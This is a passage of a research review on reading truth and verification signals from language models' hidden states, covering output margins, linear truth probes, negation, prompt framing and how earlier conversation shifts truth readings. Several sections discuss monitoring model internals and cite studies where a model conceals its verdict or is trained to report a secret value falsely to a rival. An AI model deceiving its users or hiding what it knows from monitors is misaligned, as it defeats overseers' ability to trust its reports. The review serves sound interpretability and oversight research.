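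A cutoff fitted for one prompt does not always suit another. Villuri and colleagues tested five models with various phrasings and answer words such as YES and NO, 90 combinations in all. The further the average margin was from zero, the lower the accuracy (the rank correlation was −0.93), and beyond about 2σ accuracy was at chance. The quality of the ranking changed much less, but it was poor in a separate set of prompts that used arbitrary letters, for example "B" for a conclusion that followed and "A" for one that did not. With one ordering of the options, the four-billion-parameter Qwen3 had a margin AUROC of 0.03, which means it ranked the conclusions almost perfectly backwards, and changing the cutoff cannot correct that.

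Adding four worked examples to the prompt raised the small model's accuracy to 81.9%. The examples seem to have reduced the model's bias toward yes more than they taught it logic, because the average margin fell from +4.64σ to +0.01σ while the AUROC barely changed, from 0.880 to 0.893. They also changed the order of some cases (the rank correlation between the margins before and after was 0.79), so they didn't just lower every margin by the same amount. Letting the model write up to 2,048 tokens of reasoning raised accuracy to 90.2%. No cutoff on the original margins gets that high, so the written reasoning probably added some actual computation.

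The original model's comparison was not a check, because the cutoff was so far off that the comparison changed the margin but never the answer. When the prompt included four examples, much the same comparison did decide the answer. So whether the model was checking depended largely on the prompt around the problem.

A shifted cutoff can also make a model look more capable than it is. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) added vectors to a model's hidden states and asked the model whether it detected anything. It often answered yes, but only because the vectors pushed it towards YES on every yes/no question.

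### What is left for the probe

If the small model's verdict was already in its output scores, the probe's real contribution is the difference between 0.964 and 0.887. This difference shrank in larger models:

| Qwen3 model | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, free answer | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy, limited to YES or NO | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
| Margin AUROC | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
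| Probe AUROC | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| Probe's advantage (before rounding) | 0.076 | 0.010 | 0.008 |

The eight-billion-parameter model scored low on free answers because 113 of its 1,200 replies contained neither YES nor NO, not because of logic or the cutoff.

At 8B, the 95% confidence interval for the probe's advantage runs from 0.0001 to 0.019, which barely excludes zero. Still, on the 82 conclusions that the 4B model misjudged, the probe gave the right verdict 63% of the time. But the comparison also favours the probe, because it learned from labelled examples and the margin did not. *Cognitive Dissonance* (2023) makes this point about earlier work, and reports that fine-tuning GPT2-XL, an older model, on the task gave better overall results than probing the original model.

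The constant YES seems to be a weakness of small models, at least in this family, rather than agreeableness learned from training on human approval. Villuri and colleagues found the offset in the 0.6B model before any such training, at +2.6σ, while the untuned 4B model had almost none.

### Miscalibrated, concealed or absent

Suppose a model's answers carry no information about what is true. Villuri and colleagues distinguish three possible reasons, using the margin and a probe.

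If the margin ranks the cases well, the model is miscalibrated, and a new cutoff should fix it without access to the hidden states. If a probe ranks them well and the margin does not, the verdict is concealed, as in the earlier example where the probe reads one direction and the choice between YES and NO depends on another. Fixing this requires reading or changing the model's internals. If neither does better than guessing, the verdict is absent, at least in any form a linear probe can find. A model can be partly miscalibrated and also have a partly concealed verdict, as Qwen3-0.6B did.

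In *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity*, Madiraju (2026) asked Qwen2.5-3B to judge worked solutions, some with a missing step or an invented fact, and the model answered VALID for 148 of 150 items. It may have been unable to spot the flaws, or it may have ranked the solutions well but had its cutoff in the wrong place. Distinguishing these explanations requires the margins as well as the answers.

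To test the diagnoses, Villuri and colleagues built a task in which no candidate answer looked wrong on its own. An ant starts at the origin of a grid and makes moves such as three units left and two units up, and the candidate answer gives its endpoint, such as (1, −1). Every false candidate was the true endpoint of another path of the same length. A probe given only the candidate scored exactly 0.500.

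Qwen3-0.6B again answered YES to every question. On paths of four to six moves, the margin's AUROC was 0.538 and the probe's was 0.581, so the verdict was essentially absent from both. The model apparently could not track the ant that far without writing out the steps. On paths of two or three moves, the margin's AUROC was 0.587 and the probe's was 0.704. For the 1.7-billion-parameter version, the margin's AUROC was 0.799, and a new cutoff raised accuracy from 52.5% to 70.9%.

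The long paths are the more reassuring result because they show that the probe does not detect a verdict everywhere it is applied. Concealment is less well tested. The short paths come closest to showing it, but their probe AUROC of 0.704 is weak, and no task combined a strong probe with an uninformative margin.

### Facts may be different

The best evidence for concealment comes from factual questions. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) gave three models of seven to nine billion parameters about 1,700 questions, such as which company produced a certain vehicle. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question and measured how often a score ranked a correct answer above a wrong one. They compared a probe with several output scores, including the probability of the word "True" when the model judged an answer. That probability was the best output score in every setting, but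 the probe beat it by an average of 40% in relative terms, ranging from 14% for Llama 3 to 57% for Gemma 2.

A badly placed cutoff cannot explain this gap, because the scores only had to rank answers to the same question. A bias towards "True" that raised every answer's score equally would not change the ranking. One question asked who makes the Volvo B58, a bus whose name resembles that of a BMW engine. Gemma 2 gave "True" a probability of 0.980 for both "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group", while the probe scored them 0.465 and 0.065. The probe had the benefit of training here too, which may explain part of the difference. Still, a false premise about Einstein's prize is more like these questions than like a logic puzzle, so the tiny gap at 8B should not be taken as typical.

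*Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (Park, Pyun and Jo, 2025) also argues for concealment. Its probes beat two models' own choices by about 20 percentage points on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, but barely beat them on school science questions. Editing the hidden states so that the signal for the predicted answer matched the signal for the correct one improved the models' answers. Some of the 20-point gap could be miscalibration, because it is measured against the options the models chose. But in the late layers, the signals for the predicted and correct answers lay in nearly perpendicular directions, which fits concealment better.

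To show hidden knowledge, a probe has to beat the model's output scores, corrected for any bias in the cutoff, and not just its answers. This comparison removes most of the apparent hidden knowledge for logic, but a good part of it seems to remain for facts.

### When the answer gives itself away

The comparison is harder when the model writes more than one word. Villuri and colleagues also had models write the conclusions themselves, and tried to predict from the hidden states whether those conclusions were correct. As a control, they used ten features of the visible answer, including its length, format and completeness. When two other AI models judged correctness, the ten features reached an AUROC of 0.947 for the 4B model, compared with 0.818 for the hidden states. The features did better because the models mostly failed by writing fragments and half-finished conclusions, which are visible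 in the answer itself.

Poor labels made the probes look better. When the researchers instead counted an answer as correct if it shared enough keywords with the reference, the probe scored 0.856 and seemed to work on new structures too. But keyword overlap is a property of the text, so a probe can predict it without detecting correctness. The ten features scored 0.870 on the same labels.

Other researchers have found similar shortcuts in tests for hallucinations, a model's fluent but false statements. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) reports that answer length often detects them as well as much more complicated methods. Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026), in *PARALLAX*, examined six test collections, four of which put the correct and the hallucinated answer in the same prompt. On one of these four, a simple comparison of the two texts scored 0.98 with no access to the model. On HaluBench, a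 collection without this flaw, text similarity did no better than chance, while two trained probes scored about 0.91. On another collection, none of the 22 methods they tried beat chance. Hidden states can evidently add information beyond the visible text, but a good score on one collection is weak evidence of how a method will do on another.

### Told to verify

Every prompt in the logic experiments asked for a verdict, so even the best results show only that a model can check when asked. Without a request, models may check much less often. *Don't Take the Premise for Granted* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on 1,200 mathematics problems with planted errors, with and without an instruction to look for errors. Qwen3-8B, the largest model in the logic study, pointed out 59.9% of the errors when told to look and 20.6% when not. For OpenAI's o4-mini, the figures were 74.2% and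 4.0%. Opus 5 showed a similar pattern with the overloaded steel beams.

Models may also be less likely to question a premise that helps them answer. Madiraju gave four models word problems that included no prices and asked for the total in dollars. When the question included the premise that Jones was born in Ohio, one model replied that the problem contained no financial information. When the premise was instead that Jones sold each item for $3, the model multiplied and answered $42. With a usable premise, the four models flagged the missing information 8 to 30 percentage points less often. Accepting the price was reasonable because nothing in the problem contradicted it, so this is not uncritical acceptance. But the result suggests that models often notice missing information because they can't answer without it, and that a false premise supplying that information gives them no reason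 to stop.

An unprompted check would also be harder to find with these methods. A model that is about to explain how Einstein won the 1920 prize is not choosing between YES and NO, so there is no margin between the two to measure. The nearest substitute is the model's confidence in the words it writes, but *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (Wagner, 2026) found that this confidence barely distinguishes real users' false-premise questions from sound ones.

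## Truth directions: reading a statement and being asked to judge it

The logic prompts all included a request for a judgement. Research on truth directions began with bare statements, such as "The city of Paris is in France." Researchers can compare reading with judging by presenting the same statement with and without a request for a judgement.

In 2022, Collin Burns and colleagues found a truth direction without any labels, using the fact that "yes" and "no" cannot both be right answers to one question. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell (2023) trained a small neural network on labelled statements to classify them as true or false from hidden states. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark (2023) found that a single direction could do this and often carried over to new topics. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) tested whether that direction is the same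 for every kind of statement and every prompt, which would let a monitor rely on it anywhere.

### From one fact to several steps

They gave four models true and false statements that take a growing number of steps to verify. Most of their analysis concerns Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers. At each layer, they trained a linear probe on the hidden state at the final full stop.

| Task | Example | Where a probe can read truth |
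|---|---|---|
| One fact | The city of Paris is in France. | Early to middle layers |
| One negated fact | The city of Paris is not in Australia. | Early to middle layers |
| Two facts | Paris is in France and Dortmund is in Germany. | Early to middle layers |
| Counting, 2 cities | Exactly 2 of these are in France: Paris, Marseille. | Early to middle layers |
| Counting, 5 cities | Exactly 2 of these are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund. | Late layers, less well |
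| Two counts, 6 cities | As above, but with counts for two countries | Late layers, less well |
| Arithmetic, 1 to 3 operations | (37 + 15) − 4 = 48 | Late layers, less well with more operations |

The late signal for arithmetic is consistent with the results on word problems, where small models computed the correct total too late to compare it with the wrong one. The model can count two cities by checking two facts separately, so that task only looks like an exception. With three cities, the probe's AUROC fell from about 1.0 to about 0.8, and longer lists lowered it only a little more.

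The direction also changed with the task. A probe trained on the two-city lists scored 0.57 on the five-city lists, while one trained on the five-city lists scored 0.82. So the hidden states contained information about the longer lists, but the direction learned from the two-city lists missed most of it.

### Backwards on "not"

A probe trained on plain city statements separates true from false almost perfectly on other plain statements from layer 4 onwards. On negated statements, its AUROC is close to 0 in layers 4 to 10, which means it almost always scores false statements above true ones. Levinstein and Herrmann reported in 2024 that truth probes fail on negation, and the results by layer suggest a reason.

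Let t be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let p be +1 for a plain statement and −1 for a negated one. Suppose the probe's score mixes two signals:

s = a·t + b·(t·p)

On plain statements, p is 1 and the two signals are identical, so training on them cannot separate the two. On negated statements, the score becomes (a − b)·t. If a is 4 and b is 1, true negated statements still score higher than false ones. If a is 1 and b is 4, the ranking is reversed, with a true negated statement scoring −3 and a false one +3.

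Poulis and colleagues measured how much of the truth-related variation in the hidden states each signal explained. At layer 7, the signal that flips with negation (t·p) explained about 38% and the general one (t) about 10%. At layer 12, each explained about 33%, and by layer 16 the general signal explained more. So the probe trained on plain statements works on negated ones from the middle layers on.

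In these sentences, t·p is +1 when the city and country belong together, as in "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France", and −1 when they don't. Poulis and colleagues describe what the early probes capture as surface features, but computing t·p probably requires some knowledge of geography. The early layers may encode that Paris belongs with France before later layers combine this with the word "not". A monitor reading layer 7 would then flag the true statement "Paris is not in Australia".

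### With and without the question

To compare reading with judging, the researchers used two prompts. The passive prompt contained only the statement. The other prompt asked "Is the following correct?", gave the statement, and ended with "Answer:". They trained probes at the last token of each prompt and compared the resulting directions by their cosine similarity:

cos(w, v) = w·v / (|w| |v|)

Here |w| is the length of w. The cosine is 1 when two directions are the same and 0 when they are perpendicular.

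In the early and middle layers, the passive and instructed directions had little in common on any task. For one fact, a negated fact or two facts, they became almost perpendicular. For counting and arithmetic, they were more similar in the last layers. The researchers also tried other instructions, such as asking whether the statement was TRUE or FALSE, and the directions from these differently worded instructions closely matched one another.

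A low cosine between two directions is weaker evidence of a difference than it looks. If the hidden state is (3, 3) for true statements and (−3, −3) for false ones, the perpendicular directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) both separate them perfectly. Directions also shift easily with wording. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) studied a different concept, whether a prompt looks like a test of the model, and changed the words around the task while keeping the task text identical. Directions from different framings had a cosine of about 0.37, compared with 0.9995 for directions from the same framing but different items. The close match between the differently worded instructions is therefore more informative than their distance from the passive prompt.

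Training a new probe for each prompt adds another uncertainty, because differences between the probes can look like changes in the model. In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026), a prompt tells a model a secret value and instructs it to report the value truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. Jayabahu trained probes on the ally prompts and tested whether they could read the true value on the rival prompts, using 14 variants of the system prompt. Probes retrained for each variant had AUROCs from 0.080 to 1.000. One fixed probe scored between 0.875 and 1.000 on the same variants, which indicates that retraining caused much of the apparent reversal in how the model represented the truth under some variants.

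Poulis and colleagues also applied probes trained on the passive prompt to hidden states from the instructed prompt, without retraining them. For single facts and their negations, AUROC dropped sharply in certain layers, and for the counting tasks it dropped by a large amount in all layers. It dropped less for arithmetic. A shifted cutoff, the main fault in Qwen3-0.6B's logic answers, can't explain these drops, because AUROC doesn't depend on the cutoff.

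The instruction also helped some probes generalize. At layer 25, a probe trained on one-operation sums in the passive prompt had an average AUROC of 0.96 on the three simple factual tasks, which rose to 1.0 with the instruction. The gain was larger for probes trained on two-operation sums, which transferred weakly in the passive prompt but reached 0.96 with the instruction. This suggests that asking for a verdict brings the model's representations of arithmetic and geography closer to a common format. But probes trained on simple facts did not transfer to the harder counting tasks with either prompt. In the two Gemma models, the improvement came mostly from probes trained on counting tasks, so the effect varies between model families.

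### What the added words do

The instruction changes the text as well as the task, and several control prompts help to separate their effects. Changing the final colon to a full stop made almost no difference. Two other controls kept "Answer:" at the end but replaced the question with the nonsense "Green table running bright" or with a request to read the sentence. Both moved the directions away from the passive ones, though less than a request for a judgement did, and neither improved transfer between tasks. So extra words account for part of the change in direction, but the better transfer seems to depend on asking for a judgement.

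The most revealing control kept the question "Is the following correct?" but removed "Answer:", so the probe read the hidden state at the end of the statement. Its direction stayed close to the passive one. The question came before the statement and could have affected how the model processed every word of it, but most of the difference in direction appeared only at the point where the model had to answer.

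The model may evaluate simple statements in much the same way whether or not it is asked to, and then convert the result into an answer. Or it may make a further comparison when it reaches "Answer:". The near-perfect accuracy of the passive probes favours the first explanation for simple facts, but similar directions do not prove that the model did the same computation. The researchers did not record the models' answers or change any hidden states, so their experiment does not show whether judging uses different components from reading.

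### The truth or the coming answer

At "Answer:", the hidden state also has to determine the next word. If the model judges nearly every statement correctly, the statements labeled true are nearly the same ones it is about to answer "yes" to, so a probe trained on those labels could be detecting either the statement's truth or the upcoming answer.

In Jayabahu's game, the true value and the expected answer are the same for an ally and opposite for a rival. In a nine-billion-parameter Gemma 2 trained to deceive rivals, probes trained only on ally prompts had an average AUROC of 0.006 for the true value on rival prompts. Probes trained on both kinds of prompt reached 1.000. They had about twice as many training examples, but the result still rules out the possibility that the true value had disappeared from the hidden states. Jayabahu notes that the prompt states the value, so the probe may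 be reading a retained copy of it, and that the experiment does not test whether the model uses this information.

Evidence from ordinary questions also suggests that such directions often follow the model's answer. In *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) computed a direction for each of 12 models by taking the average difference between hidden states for correct and incorrect answers to 50 questions. On three tests of knowledge, choosing answers with this direction always did worse than the best method based on the models' scores for the lettered options, by 3.4 to 26 percentage points. They conclude that on these tests the direction reads out the model's answer decision.

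On TruthfulQA, a collection of common misconceptions, however, the direction was more accurate than the output in 11 of the 12 models, by up to 41.3 points. The advantage disappeared in Qwen2.5-14B. A direction built from the answers alone kept 96% of the accuracy and also worked on true/false statements. Armstrong and colleagues infer that most of the advantage comes from the truth of the answer text, which larger models also reflect in their outputs. This weakens the case that models conceal factual knowledge in general, though misconceptions are similar to the false premises this report is about.

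### Strange wording and new tasks

Users phrase false premises in many ways, so a useful truth signal has to survive changes of wording. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) altered statements with typos, stray punctuation, translation into French and Spanish, and the inverted word order of Yoda from *Star Wars*. They trained and tested new probes on each altered version, more than 2,000 in all. A drop in AUROC therefore means that the hidden states themselves separate true from false less well, not just that a probe trained on the original wording fails on unfamiliar text.

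They measured how unfamiliar the text was by its perplexity, which is higher when the model gives the actual words lower probabilities. If a model gives every token in a sentence a probability of 1/10, the perplexity is 10. On simple true/false statements, probes on Llama-3.1-8B started at an AUROC of at least 0.96 and declined as perplexity rose. The model's own true/false judgements declined more steeply, with a slope of −0.64 compared with −0.43 for the linear probe. Translation made the probes perform worse, even though it did not make the text measurably less predictable.

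The decline was about as steep on questions the model had answered correctly in their original form, so a right answer does not guarantee a robust internal signal. Some of the alterations are unrealistic, and heavy typos might make a name unrecognisable. Negation did not cause a similar decline for the non-linear probe. This fits the layer results, because the hidden states can separate true negated statements from false ones well, even when a probe trained on plain statements labels the true ones false and the false ones true.

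*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2025) found that most probes also do poorly on tasks they weren't trained on. The researchers trained probes to predict whether a model's own answers were correct, using seven datasets covering trivia, reading comprehension, biology and mathematics. In Qwen2.5-7B, most pairs of probe directions had a cosine below 0.5, which is an angle of more than 60 degrees, so "orthogonal" in the title is a little strong. Two trivia datasets were the exception, with a cosine above 0.7 and good transfer. When the researchers limited each probe to a few of the 3,584 numbers in each hidden state, most pairs of probes had less than 15% of those numbers in common.

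Probes trained on six of the tasks did not work well on the seventh. With the default cutoff, they classified an average of 34% of the wrong answers on the new task as correct, and 69% at the 80th percentile. A more cautious method of setting the cutoff reduced the average to 9%, but the probes then identified only 24% of the correct answers.

These results contradict the transfer from sums to city facts less than they seem to. Poulis and colleagues labelled whether statements in the prompt were true, while Azizian and colleagues labelled whether the model's own answers were correct. A model can get a biology question wrong because it lacks the fact and a word problem wrong because it makes an error in the third step, and the internal signals of those failures need not be alike. A monitor for false premises needs to detect whether the input is true, but a probe trained on the model's mistakes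 may be tracking how difficult the question is.

### False, unknown and impossible

A probe with two labels has to place every statement on a scale from true to false. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) adds a third label, "neither", for statements about invented things, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." No model could have learned anything about Staakess. The paper tests 16 models of roughly 3 to 14 billion parameters on statements about cities, medicines and word meanings.

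Ordinary truth probes often confidently classified the invented statements as true or false, even though the researchers had given the probes a way to abstain. This is a serious problem for detecting uncritical acceptance, because acceptance counts as uncritical only if the model had the knowledge to reject the premise. When such a probe classifies a statement as false, the model's knowledge may contradict the statement, or the model may have no relevant knowledge.

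A probe with three labels did much better. It used every token rather than just the last one and learned separate directions for true, false and neither. The directions for true and false were not exact opposites, so a low score for truth does not necessarily mean a high score for falsehood. But the invented names may be easy to recognise simply because they are strange, so obscure real cities would be a harder test.

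Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also steered the models along these directions. They changed the hidden state just before the word that completes a statement, for example after "The city of Riga is in", and compared the effect on the correct word with the effect on a random one. Their best direction had a specific effect of 0.44 standard deviations, compared with 0.16 for the direction given by the average difference between true and false statements. The direction therefore influences how the model continues a sentence. But the sentence is not yet true or false when the intervention happens, so the experiment does not test whether the model would reject a completed statement.

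Language models seem to represent impossibility separately from ordinary falsehood, rather than as an extreme form of it. *Is This Just Fantasy?* (2025) reports that differences between average hidden states can separate probable events from impossible ones, such as someone baking a cake inside a freezer. In a small exploratory test on the four-billion-parameter Gemma 3, with 15 topics, a truth probe separated impossible statements from true ones with an AUROC of 0.93, but scored only 0.20 when separating them from ordinary falsehoods, apparently because it rated the impossible statements as less false. A probe trained on impossibility separated impossible statements from ordinary falsehoods perfectly. Its direction was nearly perpendicular to the truth direction and partly overlapped with a direction for nonsensical sentences. A monitor with only a truth direction might therefore react more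 weakly to an impossible premise than to an ordinary error such as a wrong date.

### More capable models

The best evidence for a consistent truth direction comes from larger models. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained probes on plain statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions in eight Llama models. The probes transferred to the negated statements for none of the topics in Llama-2-7B, four in Llama-3.1-8B, five in Llama-3.1-70B and all six in its instruction-tuned version. The researchers therefore attribute the failure on negation to the weaker models rather than to the probes.

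The researchers counted any AUROC above 0.5, which is chance level, as transfer, so even weak transfer qualified. They also used only one layer for each model. For Llama-3.1-8B they used layer 12, where Poulis and colleagues found the signal that flips with negation and the general signal to be equally strong. Some of the apparent difference between models may reflect how far each had shifted from one signal to the other at the chosen layer. Checking this would require comparing the models across all layers.

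Other results from Bao and colleagues are harder to dismiss. In Llama-3.1-8B, probes trained on simple statements also worked on statements joined by "and" or "or", on exam questions and on trivia. They even ranked the exam answers better than probes trained on the exam questions. On one topic, probes reached an AUROC of 1.0 with the trained model but only 0.50 to 0.58 with a random-weight version, so the probes were not creating the signal.

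The practical benefit was modest. When the probe filtered the model's trivia answers, 64% of those it accepted were correct, compared with 55% of all answers. It accepted 80% of the answers, including about 65% of the wrong ones.

Greater capability doesn't seem to make models robust to strange wording. In the tests by Haller and colleagues, Llama-3.1-70B had the steepest decline of any model (a slope of −1.53), while the four-billion-parameter Gemma 3 had the shallowest (−0.07). The larger Llama may have a more consistent truth direction for clean statements and their negations, yet lose more of it when the wording is unusual.

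### A reading with nothing to change

Suppose a probe reads the model's hidden state at the end of the sentence "Einstein won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1920" and classifies the sentence as false. The model may have retrieved 1921 and compared the two years, or it may only have detected that "1920" fits poorly with the other words. The passive experiments did not look at any output, so their probes, however accurate, could not show that the model had checked the statement.

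Marks and Tegmark shifted hidden states along a truth direction and changed whether a model labelled statements as true or false. This is good evidence that models can use such a direction when a prompt asks for a label. But a user who asks what Einstein did to earn the 1920 prize is asking for an explanation, and the same reading of "false" could appear whether the model corrects the year, accepts it or writes the novelist's newspaper report.

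## Earlier text that changes what a model represents as true

Most of those experiments showed a model one statement at a time, but in a conversation, earlier text can change what counts as true. In the novelist's story, Einstein won the prize in 1920, which is false in the real world. Bao and colleagues use "factuality" for agreement with the real world and "contextual truthfulness" for agreement with the surrounding text, which may be fictional. A monitor for false premises needs a signal that tracks factuality even when the surrounding text contradicts the facts.

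### A premise before a hypothesis

In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) measured how much a premise changes the truth reading of the statement after it. One of their prompts asks whether New York's shortest period of daylight is in December or June. It then labels as correct the premises that New York is in the northern hemisphere and that December is during winter there. The prompt ends with the hypothesis that "December" (or "June") is the correct answer. Labelling the premises "incorrect" instead denies them, which makes the text false.

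The researchers trained some probes on hypotheses alone and others on hypotheses that followed affirmed premises. For the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2, the average probabilities that the hypothesis was true were:

| | Hypothesis follows, premises affirmed | Hypothesis follows, premises denied | Hypothesis conflicts, premises denied | Hypothesis conflicts, premises affirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
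| Model's own output | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.38 |
| Probe trained without premises | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.24 |
| Probe trained with premises | 0.92 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.10 |

"Follows" and "conflicts" refer to the premises as affirmed. Denying the premises lowered the reading for "December" by 19 points even on the probe trained without any premises, and by 32 points on the other. The reading stayed above 0.5, possibly because the model had already learned these school science facts. Schouten and colleagues found no layer where a probe performed better than chance and was unaffected by the premises, so they found no separate record of what the model would have represented as true without them.

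Suppose that, before reading a text, a reader gives a premise a 90% chance of being true, and gives a hypothesis a 95% chance if the premise is true and 20% if it is false. A reader who trusts the text will give the hypothesis a 95% chance when the text affirms the premise and 20% when it denies it. A reader who relies on their own view of the premise will give it 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 20% = 87.5% in both cases. On the science questions, the most accurate probes were much closer to the reader who trusts the text. In a comparison of two versions of the OLMo model, the instruction-tuned version was closer to that reader in its later layers than the other version was, and the researchers suggest that instruction tuning makes a model more likely to represent earlier assertions as true.

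Irrelevant text also moved the probes' readings. The researchers replaced the premises with either random letters, such as "Biy ax pxss mh cqbsx kmasluhk", or unrelated facts. For the probe trained without premises, both replacements had about as large an effect as the real premises, though not necessarily in the same direction. For the probe trained with premises, the effect was a little over half as large. A shift in a truth probe's reading after new text is therefore weak evidence that the model has drawn a conclusion from that text.

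An intervention gives better evidence that the model uses the premise. In the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, the researchers shifted the hidden states of affirmed premises towards "false" in layers 8 to 14. The readings for hypotheses that followed from those premises fell by up to about ten percentage points, and the readings for conflicting hypotheses rose. So the position of a premise along the truth direction partly determines the position of later statements. But the researchers measured the result with the same direction they had shifted the premises along, and did not test whether the model's answers changed.

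*How Context Shapes Truth* (Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma, 2026) compared truth directions in four models with and without added context. Context that contradicted what a model learned in training rotated the direction more than context that agreed with it. The rotation did not consistently predict changes in the probabilities of "True" and "False", so it may reveal little about whether a model will accept a claim.

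### Opposite day

Earlier text can have more effect over a conversation. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), all at Google DeepMind, studied this in the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3. They presented yes/no questions such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?" twice each, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No". They then trained a probe on the hidden states at the answer token to separate factual from non-factual answers, holding out 10% of the questions. Because the answer is already in the text, the probe can score both answers, including the one the model would never give.

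To track the probe over a conversation, they used a margin score:

margin = Σ [φ(q, a⁺) − φ(q, a⁻)]

Here φ is the probe's score before its conversion into a probability, a⁺ is the factual answer to question q, and a⁻ is the non-factual one. If "No" scores 2 and "Yes" scores −3 on the question about sound, that question adds 5 to the margin. If "No" later scores −1 and "Yes" scores 2, it adds −3. A negative total means that the probe ranks non-factual answers above factual ones. (This is not the output margin.)

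The researchers first tried a prompt announcing that it was opposite day and asking for the opposite of every real answer. Two scripted examples followed, in which the model's answers were that all Fortune 500 companies are in Antarctica and that the Earth is larger than the sun. The margin on held-out science questions shrank after the announcement and was negative by the end of the examples. A direction for ethical and unethical answers also flipped.

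The probe was probably tracking the expected answer rather than the factual one, since Gemma 3 is unlikely to have come to represent the Earth as larger than the sun. The researchers therefore retrained the probe on ordinary questions and questions preceded by the opposite-day prompt, labeling both according to the facts. The new direction had to rank "No" above "Yes" on the question about sound with or without the prompt. They used this more robust direction in later experiments.

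### The topic flips and general facts do not

The researchers then replayed two conversations as if Gemma 3 had taken part in them. One, from earlier published research, was about the model's own consciousness. In the other, the model described the spiritual power of chakras and eventually called itself a god. At several points, the researchers measured the margin on general questions and on questions about the conversation's topic, such as "Do you experience qualia?" (subjective experiences).

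In both conversations, the margin on the topic became negative, while the margin on general questions stayed roughly stable. The model's own answers changed in a similar way:

| Questions answered correctly | Empty prompt | Opposite day | After consciousness conversation | After chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
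| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | not tested |
| Chakras | 77.8% | not tested | not tested | 0% |

The chakras conversation is the clearer case because the "correct" answers about machine consciousness are open to dispute. After that conversation, the model got every question about chakras wrong but still answered 95% of general questions correctly. The reversal appeared across the later layers, starting at about the layer where factuality first became readable.

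Gemma 3 wrote neither conversation, so its representations can change without it generating the claims itself. The researchers saw a similar reversal when they had the consciousness conversation with Gemma 3 itself. The reversal was somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version, and the four-billion-parameter version showed little change. There is less evidence from other model families. Qwen3 14B reproduced the opposite-day result, but it answered the consciousness questions at about chance level even with an empty prompt, so there was no baseline for testing a reversal.

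Stories had much less effect than the conversations. After the model appeared to write a science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun, the readings for questions about it hardly moved. A story about a language model with Gemma's name becoming conscious moved them somewhat more. This suggests the readings may help distinguish fiction from falsehoods the model has accepted, though the evidence comes from only two stories.

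### Adoption, role or artefact

When Lampinen and colleagues replayed an argument between two copies of a model, one claiming to be conscious and the other denying it, the readings swung back and forth with the speaker. This counts against the explanation that the model has adopted the premise and now represents it as true of the world, because a lasting change of view should not reverse with every message.

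Experiments on facts in prompts also suggest that a model can use a false claim without adopting it. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) gave Meta's Llama 3.3 70B system prompts (instructions placed before a conversation) written to convince it of false claims, such as that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. The model used these claims in tasks such as writing code for a smart oven, but often abandoned them when told to answer from common sense or when a second model argued against them. Its hidden states for the claims also remained distinct from those for genuine knowledge.

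Lampinen and colleagues prefer the explanation that the model is playing a role and its representations follow what is true for that role. This fits the argument between the two copies and could also explain the stories. A user who asks a factual question after a story normally wants the real answer, but a user who asks about chakras after the model has claimed to be a god has given it no reason to stop playing that role.

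Playing a role may not be enough to change what a model represents as true, however. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B play 15 historical characters, including Darwin. When given a system prompt, the model identified itself as the character every time. Yet false claims the character would have believed, such as that the luminiferous aether transmits light, stayed close to other false claims on a truth probe. Fine-tuning the model on 300 answers in character moved these claims only 5% of the way from the average false statement to the average true one. When challenged, the fine-tuned model stood by 14% of them.

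The two experiments used different models and probes, which could explain some of the disagreement. The statement's position probably doesn't explain it, because Sturgeon and colleagues got similar results when they moved the statement from the user's message to the model's. The content of the earlier text seems more important. Sturgeon and colleagues' prompts described who the character was and what the character could know, while the conversations replayed to Gemma 3 contained the model's own claims about the topic. The probe's output may depend on whether a statement agrees with those claims.

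A more sceptical explanation is that the probe never measured belief. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, 2025) showed in a one-layer toy transformer that a truth direction can arise because true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near false ones. Recognising which kind of text it is reading helps the model predict the next word. A direction learned this way would be sensitive to context. But if the direction tracked only how reliable the text was overall, the chakras conversation should have disturbed the readings for general facts too, and it mostly did not.

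The effect of random letters also supports the sceptics, and Schouten and colleagues conclude that current truth probes do not justify attributing beliefs to models. Behaviour cannot settle the question either. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) defines a belief shift as a change in what a model states or does after it has read more text, so Gemma 3's beliefs about chakras shifted by that definition, whichever explanation is right. The evidence favours a reversible signal tied to the topic and the current speaker over lasting adoption of the beliefs, but it comes from a handful of conversations.

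### Why general control questions miss the change

For a monitor, all three explanations lead to the same problem. Suppose a probe's score combines truth in the world with agreement with the earlier text:

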